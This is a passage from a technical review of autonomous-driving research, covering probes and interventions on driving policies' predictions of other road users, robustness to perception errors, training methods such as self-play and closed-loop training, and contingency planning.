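Jeon and colleagues examined simulated crashes, comparing each cell's probability from the probe shortly before impact with that cell's average over whole drives. If the policy had anticipated the danger, the probability for the other vehicle's location should have risen well before the crash. In the imitation policy, the signal was weak and scattered 4, 3 and 2 seconds before impact, and became strong near the ego vehicle only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but there were far fewer crashes to analyze.

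Jeon and colleagues consider one second before a crash too late to avoid it. At 10 m/s, the ego vehicle has 10 m left and would need to brake immediately at 5 m/s² to stop in time. At 15 m/s, it would need to brake at 7.5 m/s². Uber's software in Tempe also detected the emergency too late, 1.2 seconds before impact.

The analysis includes only drives that ended in a crash, which weakens the conclusion. Any cases in which the policies recognised a dangerous vehicle 3 seconds ahead and avoided it would not appear in the data. A comparison with near misses would show whether early recognition is more common in those than in crashes.

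### Changing a prediction to see whether the plan changes

To find out whether the policies use their predictions, Jeon and colleagues altered those predictions. They chose another vehicle and a cell that it should appear to be heading for. They averaged the probe's weights for that cell across the four future times, multiplied the average by a strength factor and added the result to the vehicle's activations in an early layer. They left everything else unchanged, ran the rest of the network as usual and used a second probe to decode the ego vehicle's plan from a later layer.

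In some cases the researchers changed the prediction, for instance by placing the other vehicle in the ego vehicle's path, to see whether the ego plan would adapt. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The table shows the number of cases in which the decoded plan changed as it should.

| Model | Testing adaptation | Correcting a wrong prediction | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
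| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

This is better evidence that predictions of other vehicles influence the plan than a probe score would be. The imitation policy changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for speeding up.

The evidence that correcting a misprediction improves the plan is much weaker, because it comes from only 34 cases. Even the reinforcement learning result, 5 successes in 5 cases, is compatible with a true success rate of 48%. Jeon and colleagues also show a few examples in which they steered the prediction to a random cell, but they give no overall success rate for random changes. Without that rate, it is hard to tell how many plans changed because of the new prediction and how many would have changed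 after any disturbance of that size.

The coarse grid is also a limitation. A cell is more than three lanes wide, so a car can change lanes without leaving it. Suppose the oncoming car at the intersection is travelling at 10 m/s and may brake at 3 m/s² to yield. After one second, the yielding car is only 1.5 m behind where it would have been without braking, usually in the same cell. After three seconds, the difference is 13.5 m. Knowing the correct cell one second ahead therefore gives almost no information about whether the driver intends to yield.

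The plans were also decoded from activations, and no vehicle drove them, so the intervention isn't evidence that there would be fewer crashes. All three models receive clean object data, without the perception errors that cause many mispredictions. The paper lists a goal position for every other vehicle among the inputs to the two driving policies. This may be a misprint for current position, which the list omits. If it isn't, the policies receive some of the information that a real vehicle has to infer.

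### Removing other road users

Jeon and colleagues tested the behaviour of two driving policies without a probe by deleting a random share of the other vehicles from 10,000 scenes. When the ego vehicle was alone, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their destinations, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. The effect shrank with more training data.

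Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies rely spuriously on other vehicles. Unfamiliarity could also explain the result, since the training data contain few scenes with a single vehicle. These explanations overlap, because a policy trained only in traffic may learn to find the lane by following other cars, which it can't do on an empty road.

An earlier test had found the same weakness in predictors. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to watch recordings from Waymo's vehicles and mark every agent that could have influenced how the vehicle drove. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as relevant if any of them marked it. On average, only 13% of agents counted as relevant. The researchers then deleted the others and had models predict the Waymo vehicle's path again. Since the deleted agents had not affected the drive, the prediction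 should have stayed the same.

Average error hid most of the effect. For the MultiPath++ predictor, average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 m, because the error fell in many scenes and rose in others. The typical change in a single scene, ignoring direction, was 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error. Across the models, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%, and in a few scenes the error changed by several metres. Some of the new predictions broke the rules of the road map, which suggests that the models had been using irrelevant cars to infer where the road was.

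The models did, however, give relevant agents more weight than irrelevant ones. Deleting the relevant agents changed the error by 0.145 m on average, while deleting the same number of irrelevant agents changed it by 0.051 m.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested the opposite case, pedestrians who did matter. They erased the pedestrians from real camera images and compared the plans of six released policies with and without them. In 787 combinations of policy, scene and speed, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within 1 m of where that person actually walked. Seeing the pedestrian shifted the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these combinations (1.9%).

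Many of these cases are somewhat artificial, because the recording vehicle was usually stationary and the researchers told the policies that it was moving at 4 or 8 m/s. At the true speed there were only 53 relevant cases, one of which counted as avoidance, so the rate was the same but much less certain. The plans also covered just 2.5 seconds and were never driven, so a policy might still brake at the next update. But most human drivers would already be responding to a pedestrian within reach of a 2.5-second plan, and the median change in clearance was at most 3 cm for every policy.

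### Driving by the ego vehicle's own motion

A policy that makes little use of other agents must base its plan on something else, such as the ego vehicle's own motion. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that the vehicle drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes data. They built a network that received only the vehicle's speed, acceleration, turning and driving command. Its planned path was on average 0.35 m from the human path, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD when those systems also received the vehicle's motion in their planners.

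They then gave VAD blank camera images. Its detection score fell to zero, but its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. With normal images but half the true speed as input, the error rose to 3.19 m. Any sensible planner should respond to a change in its own speed, so this larger error is less serious than it looks. The small change with blank images is hard to justify, because a vehicle that can't see should not produce nearly the same plan.

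This shortcut works poorly in closed-loop driving. In *DriveE2E*, AD-MLP, which also plans from the ego vehicle's motion alone, had a driving score of 29.01, while UniAD scored 77.62. Removing vehicles that the ego vehicle's cameras had not captured raised AD-MLP's score slightly, to 29.87. AD-MLP can't detect other vehicles, so it couldn't respond to their removal, and its score rose only because there were fewer vehicles to hit.

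Newer policies still depend heavily on their own motion and route. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, examined a single-camera planner with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, so researchers don't have to choose in advance what to look for. They fed the planner 9,000 images, each with several combinations of route and recent motion. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, the route 26.1% and the recent motion 24.0%. Combined effects involving the image explained a further 18.5%. These shares depend on how different the chosen routes and motions were, so they don't measure how much the planner relies on its camera in ordinary traffic.

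Gagvani and colleagues also edited images to add a pedestrian or a stop sign, or to turn a traffic light red. They compared how each feature changed after the edit with how the planner's braking changed when they amplified the feature directly. The two changes went in the same direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, and their correlation was only 0.17. Some features that respond to a pedestrian therefore have little effect on braking.

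### Detected vehicles and stated reasons

Detecting a vehicle doesn't ensure a response to it either. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) analysed crashes by the DiffusionDrive policy in NeuroNCAP, the benchmark of scripted encounters, and found that the policy had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of them. They call these planning failures, but their test checks only detection, so a misjudged intention would count as a planning failure too. DiffusionDrive also detected the other vehicle in about 93% of all episodes, including those without a crash, so detection was nearly as common when it avoided the collision. Better detection would have prevented few of these crashes, but the analysis doesn't show whether better prediction would have helped.

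Vision-language-action models can write down why they are slowing or turning, which seems to offer an easier way to find out. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited that text in four models and measured how far the planned path moved. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to changes in meaning, but even the edit with the largest effect moved its path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler generally had a larger effect than changing its meaning.

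When Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA. The measure may partly explain Alpamayo's poor result, because a car that nudges right on a road curving left still ends up on the left. The editing results don't have this weakness, and they are enough reason not to treat a sentence such as "the cyclist is about to turn" as a record of the prediction behind a plan.

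### When ignoring others looks like robustness

If a policy doesn't use information about other road users, errors about their intentions can't affect its plan. When a tracker wrongly reports that an oncoming car is braking, the plan stays the same. A test that measures only how much perception errors change the plan will therefore rate the policy as robust.

A test that reports only the change in a policy's score doesn't show how safe the policy is. Suppose two policies each make 1,000 left turns, and in 100 of them an oncoming driver will not yield. The first policy predicts what the driver will do and waits when necessary. It misreads 2 of the 100 drivers with clean perception and 6 with noisy perception, and crashes each time. The second policy always turns without waiting, so it crashes 100 times in both conditions. Noise triples the first policy's crashes and doesn't change the second's,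 but the first policy is still far safer.

A policy that ignores other road users can also look safe if it drives timidly. In a separate set of scenes with pedestrians, Yang, Huang and colleagues found that DiffusionDrive planned to travel only half as far as the human driver had. At an assumed speed of 8 m/s, its plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases, and in 9.2% when the pedestrian had been erased from the image. AutoVLA planned to travel about as far as the human, and its plans hit the pedestrian in 32.1% of cases, and in 29.8% after the erasure. Erasing the pedestrian therefore made little difference to either policy. DiffusionDrive mostly avoided collisions because it stopped short, and it would lose that protection if further training made it drive at a normal pace.

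## Training methods meant to make policies less fragile

A useful training method has to improve a policy's results on faulty input without making them much worse on correct input or teaching the policy to ignore other road users. Researchers have tried to do this by changing different parts of training, including the tracks used to train predictors and the simulated drivers that policies encounter.

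### Training on faulty detections

The most direct remedy is to train the predictor on the kinds of perception errors that occur on the road. Engineers can collect these errors from a real detector and tracker, as the winners of the 2024 Argoverse 2 challenge did, or add artificial errors to clean data. Real errors have realistic statistics but are specific to one detector, so replacing the detector may mean retraining the predictor. Artificial errors are easy to generate, and the correct positions are known.

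Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2024), in *RealTraj*, used artificial mistakes to train a predictor for pedestrians. They generated 2,000 synthetic sequences of walking people, deleted some past positions at random and shifted others. The network had to forecast each person's path from this damaged record. It also had to fill in the deleted positions, recover the true place of the shifted ones and work out which positions belonged to the same person. Training minimised the sum

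L = L_F + αL_M + βL_D + γL_I,

where the four terms are the errors on forecasting, filling in, correcting and identifying, and α, β and γ set how much the extra tasks count. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on real recordings with correct positions.

The identification task is necessary because the network receives no tracks, only everyone's recent positions without identities. This input design, rather than the training, keeps a tracker that swaps two people from affecting the network.

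The table gives the ADE on recordings from a mobile robot.

| Training before fine-tuning | Clean input | Missed detections | Shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 m | 0.91 m | 0.84 m |
| Forecasting only | 0.42 m | 0.53 m | 0.70 m |
| Forecasting and the three extra tasks | 0.36 m | 0.42 m | 0.43 m |

Shifted positions added 0.28 m to the error of the network trained only to forecast, but 0.07 m to that of the fully trained one. Full training also reduced the error on clean input by 14%. One likely reason is that a network without tracks has to determine who is who even when every position is correct, so the extra tasks help there too. The best version of the network had an error of 0.35 m on the robot recordings, against 0.39 m for the best predictor that receives clean tracks. It did slightly worse than such predictors on ETH-UCY, an older set of pedestrian recordings (0.51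 m against 0.49 m).

Another test used a version of ETH-UCY with missing positions. Counting only the best of 20 forecasts, the network's average error was 0.30 m, against 0.45 m for EqMotion, a track-based predictor that was given tracks whose gaps a separate program had filled in. Most of that difference comes from one of the five scenes, outside a hotel, where the network's error was 0.20 m and EqMotion's was 0.72 m. Across the other four scenes, the averages were about 0.34 m and 0.38 m.

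These are all forecasts of pedestrians, and none was used to drive a vehicle. The method also can't forecast a person the detector misses at the moment of the forecast, which is the worst error Xu, Chambon and colleagues considered.

### Passing uncertainty to the predictor

Perception software usually calculates more than it passes on. Suppose a detector rates an object at the roadside as 60% likely to be a cyclist and 40% likely to be a pedestrian. Suppose also that the predictor gives a cyclist in that position a 5% chance of crossing the road and a pedestrian a 50% chance. If it receives only the top label, it forecasts a 5% chance of crossing. If it receives both probabilities, it can calculate

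0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.23.

A planner that slows down whenever the chance of crossing exceeds 10% would slow down in the second case but not in the first.

The weighted forecast is also steadier. If the next scan makes the object 55% likely to be a pedestrian, the forecast based on the top label jumps from 5% to 50%, while the weighted one rises from 23% to 30%. In Tempe, where the label changed repeatedly, a weighted forecast would have continued to include a crossing path if the classifier had given "pedestrian" a reasonable probability and the software had included a crossing goal for pedestrians.

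The same idea works for position. A covariance matrix describes how large the position error is likely to be in each direction and how the errors in different directions are related. If perception places a pedestrian 1 m outside the ego vehicle's lane with a standard deviation of 0.25 m sideways, the chance that the pedestrian is in the lane is about 0.003%, assuming normally distributed errors. With the same estimated position but a standard deviation of 1 m, the chance is 16%.

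Links between detections can be uncertain too. When two pedestrians pass close together, one heading along the pavement and one towards the road, the tracker may give its best guess at which is which a probability of only 55%. It can pass on both versions with their probabilities, so that the predictor doesn't attach the wrong history to the person about to cross. The number of versions can double with each ambiguous meeting, reaching 1,024 after ten, so a practical system has to drop the unlikely ones.

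In 2022, Ivanovic and colleagues published HAICU, the predictor that uses class probabilities, and Weng and colleagues gave a predictor the tracker's matching scores in place of finished tracks. HAICU has the better evidence from driving, since it clearly improved the closed-loop score on nuPlan with long forecasts, although its displacement error was larger. When perception is certain, the weighted forecast is the same as the ordinary one, so the method should have no drawback. But classifiers are seldom certain, and a planner that responds to every unlikely path will sometimes slow down when no one is in its way.

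The method depends on the perception system assigning low confidence to labels that are likely to be wrong. If the detector is 99% confident that a pedestrian is a cyclist, the weighted chance of crossing is 5.5%, close to the forecast based on the top label alone.

### Training perception and prediction together

Joint training removes the need to decide in advance what information the perception module should pass on. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues argue that a poorly chosen interface between modules loses information. Separate training penalizes a detector equally for misjudging the heading of a parked car and that of an oncoming one. Joint training adds a penalty when such an error makes a forecast worse, and adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce it.

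Papais, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ForeSight*, trained a camera-based system that has no separate tracker and feeds its forecasts back into detection. The system keeps a memory of learned features for 128 objects over four past frames, along with forecasts of where each object will be during the next six seconds. When the next images arrive, the detector uses those forecasts as starting points for its search. A car half-hidden behind a van is easier to find if a forecast already places it there.

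The main measure, end-to-end prediction accuracy, rises with the number of agents that the system both detects and forecasts correctly, and falls with the number of false detections. The table compares nuScenes results for systems that use the same type of image network. Detection score is mean average precision, and forecast error is minADE over six seconds for the agents each system detected.

| System | Detection score | End-to-end accuracy | Forecast error |
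|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR detector, assuming constant velocity | 0.486 | 45.3% | 1.64 m |
| UniAD | 0.382 | 45.6% | 0.708 m |
| ForeSight | 0.502 | 54.9% | 0.689 m |

ForeSight and UniAD are both jointly trained, so ForeSight's lead of 9.3 percentage points isn't evidence for joint training itself. Their forecasts were almost equally accurate for the agents they found. ForeSight led mostly because it found more agents with fewer false detections, and a good detector with a simple constant-velocity predictor nearly matched UniAD. With the most powerful image network in the study, ForeSight's lead over the constant-velocity system shrank from 9.6 to 5.9 points, so part of the benefit may disappear as detectors improve.

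A second comparison looks more relevant. A predictor trained on correct tracks had an error of 2.83 m when given tracks built from the system's own detections, while one that worked directly from the detections had an error of 1.05 m. But the first predictor was also trained on nuScenes' standard prediction data, which covers only selected objects, so the 1.78 m improvement reflects both dropping the tracker and the different training. The effect on detection is smaller but easier to interpret. With the same four frames of history, adding forecasts and feeding them back raised the detection score from 0.440 to 0.463.

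Jointly trained models have no clean-input score to compare, because they have no point at which researchers could simply insert correct tracks. They also take more computing time. With a small image network, ForeSight processed 23.5 frames a second, compared with 31.7 for the StreamPETR detector. All these results are open-loop.

The main argument against joint training is that it makes faults harder to locate. Rerunning ForeSight's forecast with hand-checked positions wouldn't isolate the fault, because the forecast also uses learned features, and correcting a box wouldn't correct errors in those features. A bad forecast can also direct the detector to the wrong place, and the resulting detection then affects the next forecast, so an investigator might have to work back through many frames to find where the error began.

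Separate modules don't guarantee that a change is safe, as the school-bus recall showed, but Waymo's engineers did find the cause within weeks. A compromise, which won the Argoverse 2 challenge, is to train the predictor on its own detector's output while still passing boxes and tracks between the two. This can't recover information that the boxes leave out, but it seems the better choice for a company that has to explain its crashes to a regulator, at least until a jointly trained system clearly performs better in actual driving.

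### Training against the worst small error

Random errors rarely hit a predictor's weakest point. Adversarial training looks for that point at every step. It chooses the parameters θ to solve

min_θ average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where x is the input, y the correct future path, f_θ the predictor and δ an error no larger than ε. An inner search finds the error that does the most damage, and the training step then adjusts the predictor to withstand it. If the inner search takes ten steps, training costs roughly ten times as much. Jiao and colleagues applied a version of the method to trajectory prediction in 2023.

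A small example shows why accuracy on clean data tends to suffer. Suppose a model forecasts how much further than average a car will travel in three seconds. Its only input is u, the difference between the car's speed and the average, and its forecast is w × u. With correct input, w = 3 is perfect. Now let an adversary alter the measured speed by up to 0.5 m/s, and suppose that the cars in the training data differ from the average by 0.4 m/s in one direction or the other. The worst-case error is then

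(3 − w) × 0.4 + w × 0.5 = 1.2 + 0.1w

for any w between 0 and 3. It is smallest at w = 0, so the model learns to ignore speed altogether. Its worst-case error falls from 1.5 to 1.2 m, but its error on clean input rises from zero to 1.2 m.

If the cars differed from the average by 1 m/s instead, w = 3 would remain the best choice and there would be no loss. The loss therefore occurs with cues smaller than the error the adversary may add. This is a problem for judging intentions, because the first sign that a driver means to yield is a slight drop in speed. A predictor trained to resist errors of that size may recognise the yield later than an ordinary one.

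The benefit is also limited because the "worst case" includes only errors that the adversary is allowed to make. An adversary that can shift positions by up to half a metre never deletes a car or merges two people's tracks. A model could resist every such shift and still fail when the detector loses a pedestrian for a second. Models tested under attack should therefore also be tested on ordinary detector output, where the errors are often larger but not chosen to mislead the predictor.

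### Training on the results of the policy's own driving

Closed-loop training exposes an imitation-trained policy to its own steering errors. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) trained networks to forecast the ego vehicle's path for the next six seconds, which serves as its plan. In training, the simulated vehicle follows the first two seconds of that path. The network then makes a new forecast from wherever the vehicle ends up, and another after two more seconds. Training compares every forecast with the human driver's path, so the network learns to steer back towards that path.

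The network outputs several possible paths, but the vehicle can follow only one. Yadav and colleagues corrected each path only for situations that had arisen from following it. When they dropped this restriction, the final displacement error on nuScenes rose from 7.88 to 12.51 m with a new plan every half second, and the collision rate rose from 3.08% to 3.50%.

They also stopped the training from adjusting an earlier forecast to make the next one easier. If the vehicle drifts left and the second forecast is poor as a result, training could teach the network to recover from the drift, or it could change the first forecast so that the vehicle ends up where the second is easier to make. Networks trained without this restriction had their fewest collisions at exactly the replanning interval used in training.

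The table gives results with a new plan every half second.

| Dataset | Collisions, ordinary training | Collisions, closed-loop training | Off the road, ordinary training | Off the road, closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

Collisions fell by 22%, 35% and 17%. On nuScenes, the two kinds of training had the same collision rate for the first 1.5 seconds and different rates after that. This fits the explanation that the benefit comes from correcting accumulated drift.

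The loss of accuracy on clean input was small. When each network made a single six-second forecast from a recorded situation, the final error of its top path was unchanged on nuScenes and lower on DeepScenario. On Argoverse 2 it rose from 4.44 to 4.75 m, well beyond the variation between training runs, although the paper describes the two methods as matching in this setting.

Even after closed-loop training, frequent replanning increased collisions. On nuScenes, the collision rate was 2.38% with a new plan every two seconds and 3.08% with one every half second. This weakness matters because a real vehicle may replan ten times a second.

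The networks learned to recover from errors in their own vehicle's position, which is a different problem from misjudging another road user's intention. They received correct data about other agents, who followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did. Yadav and colleagues tried to make these agents react by forecasting their movements too, but tied each forecast to the agent's recorded destination, and the agents mostly repeated their recorded paths.

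*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) comes closer to addressing faulty perception by training a student policy to drive from simulated images. A teacher policy, which receives correct object data, supplies the right response in each situation the student reaches. The student should therefore get corrections when it misjudges an image as well as when it drifts. This training, followed by adaptation to real images, produced a 60% gain over a baseline score of 20.7. The gain combines the effects of better perception, better recovery and practice among other policy-controlled vehicles, so it can't be credited to any one of them. Pedestrians and cyclists still replayed their recorded movements.

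### Self-play with varied drivers

In self-play, the other simulated road users are copies of the policy in training, so the traffic improves as the policy does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way in the Gigaflow simulator. Training covered 1.6 billion km, with up to 150 road users in each simulated world, and used no human driving data.

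The researchers gave each copy of the policy its own random reward weights so that the policy would meet different kinds of drivers. The basic penalty for a collision, for example, ranged from 0 to 3, which produced both reckless and cautious drivers, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. Each driver received its own weights and destination but not those of other drivers. The researchers also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The policy did not learn from these impaired drivers' own experience, so it had to cope with their behaviour without adopting it.

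The simulated perception errors were much simpler. The researchers added noise to the vehicle's measurements of its own state and to its movements, hid 40% of the points marking the road edge and half of those marking lanes, and let each driver observe only the 20 nearest road users. They don't mention adding phantom cars or errors in other vehicles' measured positions.

The policy's input covers only the current moment and includes no tracks, so a broken track can't affect it. However, the input also leaves out other vehicles' acceleration, so the policy has an oncoming car's speed, say 8 m/s, but no indication of whether the driver is slowing down.

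The policy set new best scores on three benchmarks, nuPlan, Waymax and CARLA, without training on any of them. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the previous best. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43% of scenes, against 4.59% for an imitation-trained policy. The nuPlan and Waymax scenes come from real sensor data and contain some hidden objects and wrong traffic-light states, so these two results are limited evidence that the policy tolerates perception errors. In CARLA the policy received exact object positions.

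Its most quoted result, more than 3 million km of driving between incidents, comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of the same policy. For that test, the researchers set every driver to prioritise safety, removed the noise in the vehicles' movements and made other vehicles appear slightly larger than they were. The result measures how safely careful copies of one policy drive around each other, which may differ from how safely the policy drives around humans.

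### Which variations help

Self-play combines many changes, so the benchmark scores don't show whether the varied drivers or the noise made the policy robust. In one separate test, run with about 30% of the full computing budget, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared training on all the simulated experience with training that discarded moments from which the policy had little to learn. Without this filter, the policy levelled off at a substantially lower score on one of the CARLA benchmarks, but this comparison didn't isolate the effect of either the varied drivers or the noise. Their analysis of the reward weights shows that changing the weights changes how the policy drives, but it doesn't show that meeting varied drivers makes the policy safer.

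Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained smaller policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and confirmed that the random weights produce dangerous encounters. They drew each vehicle's collision weight evenly from between 0 and 1. Vehicles with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA unless training also randomly altered, by up to 10%, how strongly each vehicle responded to steering and acceleration. This variation prepares a policy for an unfamiliar vehicle, but not for faulty perception.

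*DriveZero* (2026) more directly compares plain self-play with versions that add perturbations, data augmentation or both. Plain self-play averaged 93.11 over six closed-loop evaluations, and the other versions averaged between 92.24 and 92.40, so the extra variation lowered the average by less than one point. The average doesn't measure whether the variation helps when perception fails, which would require a separate score under perception errors. Self-play also had no consistent advantage over training a single vehicle among recorded and rule-based traffic, although the self-play versions had twice as many training updates.

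Self-play policies have a different weakness when they share the road with people. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which one copy of their policy approached from a main road and another from a side road with a line requiring it to give way. There were no collisions, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. The copies had learned a convention for who goes first that was almost unrelated to the traffic rules.

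A human driver on the main road would usually expect to go first. A policy on the side road that expects the other vehicle to yield, as its copies often do in self-play, would misread that driver's intention even with perfect perception. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, in which pure self-play can produce driving conventions that are effective but incompatible with people. Its remedy is to add a small amount of human driving data.

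Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists differ from its cars in size and in settings such as acceleration, but according to *SHRED* (2026) they follow the same basic rules of motion and choose goals in the same way. A simulated pedestrian therefore moves like a very small car and can't step sideways off a kerb. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own way of moving, its own rewards and its own goals. *TerraZero* (2026) makes the same criticism of Gigaflow's uniform motion and adds that Gigaflow's maps are synthetic.

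### Whether the gains carry over

Every detector will eventually make a mistake that its developers didn't simulate, so a training method is more useful if it also helps with errors that weren't used in training. The table compares the main results on this point.

| Study | What training included | How the researchers measured the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fujii and colleagues | Random gaps and shifts in pedestrians' positions | Prediction error |
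| The nuPlan test of HAICU | Uncertain classes | Closed-loop driving |
| Papais and colleagues | The system's own detection errors | Detection and prediction scores |
| Yadav and colleagues | The ego vehicle's own drift | Simulated driving among replayed agents |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Varied and impaired drivers, simple noise | Closed-loop driving |

In the pedestrian study, training on one kind of error may have helped with another. When Fujii and colleagues removed the task of correcting shifted positions, the error on shifted input rose only from 0.43 to 0.45 m, but it rose to 0.51 m when they removed the task of filling in missing positions. Learning to fill gaps apparently helped more with shifted positions than learning to correct shifts did. The evidence is limited because the damaged input may have contained both kinds of error whichever task was removed. Both kinds were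 also random, and random errors are easier to cope with than a lasting offset.

The benefits of closed-loop training carried over to replanning intervals that the networks hadn't trained with, which is useful, but a new interval is only a small change. The strongest evidence of transfer to new behaviour is that Gigaflow's policy also worked on unfamiliar maps and among drivers controlled by other software, though those drivers mostly followed simple rules. In CARLA, pedestrians and cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to anyone caused 20% of the policy's recorded infractions. The researchers argue that only a policy tailored to that scenario could avoid such collisions. That may be true of CARLA's pedestrians, but real people sometimes run into the road without looking too, and a careful driver slows down where they might.

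The methods with the best driving results were mostly trained on correct information about other agents, while those trained on faulty detections have mostly been scored only on prediction. HAICU is the main exception. Sisask and colleagues hope to put their policy on real roads in Tartu, but conclude that they will first have to add hidden objects and detection errors to its training.

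## Safeguards that act while the vehicle drives

No training set contains every perception error or every way of driving, so developers add safeguards that work during the drive. A planner can avoid relying on a single forecast, and a monitor can raise an alarm when perception or prediction seems to be failing. Fixed rules can override a plan that leaves too little room to stop. Any of these safeguards can also make the vehicle brake unnecessarily, as two Zoox test vehicles did in 2024 before motorcyclists ran into them.

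### A first move that suits several futures

An ego vehicle is driving at 18 m/s (65 km/h), 40 m from a car creeping out of a driveway. The car's driver may stop to look or may pull out, and the ego vehicle probably needs another second of observation to tell which. The table compares three things the ego vehicle could do during that second. The last column assumes that the brakes reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² immediately.

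| Action for one second | Speed afterwards | Road left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 18 m/s | 22 m | 23 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 16 m/s | 23 m | 18 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 14 m/s | 24 m | 14 m |

If the vehicle holds its speed and the car then blocks the lane, the vehicle can no longer stop in time. Braking at 4 m/s² for one second leaves 10 m to spare. The vehicle travels only 2 m less during that second, but its lower speed shortens the stopping distance by 9 m. If the car's driver was only stopping to look, the vehicle has lost 4 m/s and can carry on.

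A contingency planner works out a separate continuation for each plausible future but makes them all begin the same way, so the vehicle can postpone its choice. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast this with reactive methods, which switch to a fallback only after the vehicle has detected the event that calls for it. They argue that a planner should prepare for both outcomes while the other driver's choice is open, even if one outcome is much more likely. As an illustration, they suggest treating the other driver's choice as settled once one outcome has a probability above 95%.

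A threshold like this works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. With a forecast as overconfident as Zoox's for the creeping car, the planner could discard the future in which the car stopped.

### What branching gains

Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, tested the idea on 100 simulated merges into traffic. Their planner minimises

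Σₛ πₛ Σₖ J(zₖ,ₛ, uₖ,ₛ),

where πₛ is the probability of future s, and J is the cost of being in state z and applying controls u at step k. The controls must be the same in every future until a chosen branching time. A learned predictor supplied six forecasts for each nearby vehicle, and the planner grouped forecasts that left the ego vehicle almost the same room to drive.

| Planner | Completed merges | Aborted merges | Collisions | Computing time |
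|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely forecast only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 36 ms |
| One plan to suit four forecasts | 87% | 13% | 0% | 64 ms |
| Four branches, forecasts not grouped | 92% | 7% | 1% | 233 ms |
| Two branches, forecasts grouped | 96% | 4% | 0% | 64 ms |

The planner that made one plan to suit every forecast was safe but overcautious, because it did not account for the information the vehicle would soon gain. The branching planner stayed safe and completed more merges. However, the simulated drivers followed the IDM formula, the tests added no perception errors, and 100 runs are too few to rule out rare collisions.

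The vehicle can't postpone its choice indefinitely. In one intersection scene, the planner estimated that it needed 1.7 seconds to become confident about the other vehicles' intentions, but its preferred options could begin with the same actions for only 0.9 seconds. It therefore replaced the faster option with a more cautious one. A version without this check failed to cross safely.

The number of possible futures can also grow quickly. Four pedestrians who may each cross or wait give 16 combinations, but *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) uses only five branches. The car has to prepare to stop for the nearest person who crosses, so there is one branch for each pedestrian who could be that person, and one in which nobody crosses. The paper's baseline planner prepares to stop for any pedestrian whose intention is unclear.

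Learned planners can use branching too. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to generate joint paths for the ego vehicle and its neighbours. The network proposes three four-second opening segments, each with three continuations. In nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, CoPlanner scored 79.0 out of 100, against 75.3 for a planner with the same type of network but no branching. With a module added to each planner to refine its output, the scores were 93.1 and 92.9. On a set of harder scenes, the refined CoPlanner scored 78.6, below the other planner's 82.0.

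How CoPlanner chooses a plan may limit its safety benefit. It averages each plan's score over the three continuations with equal weight. A plan that scores 0 in one continuation because of a crash and 100 in the other two averages 67, so it ranks above a plan that scores 60 in all three. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the average ignores how likely each continuation is, and that the planner can fail if every continuation it generates is unworkable.

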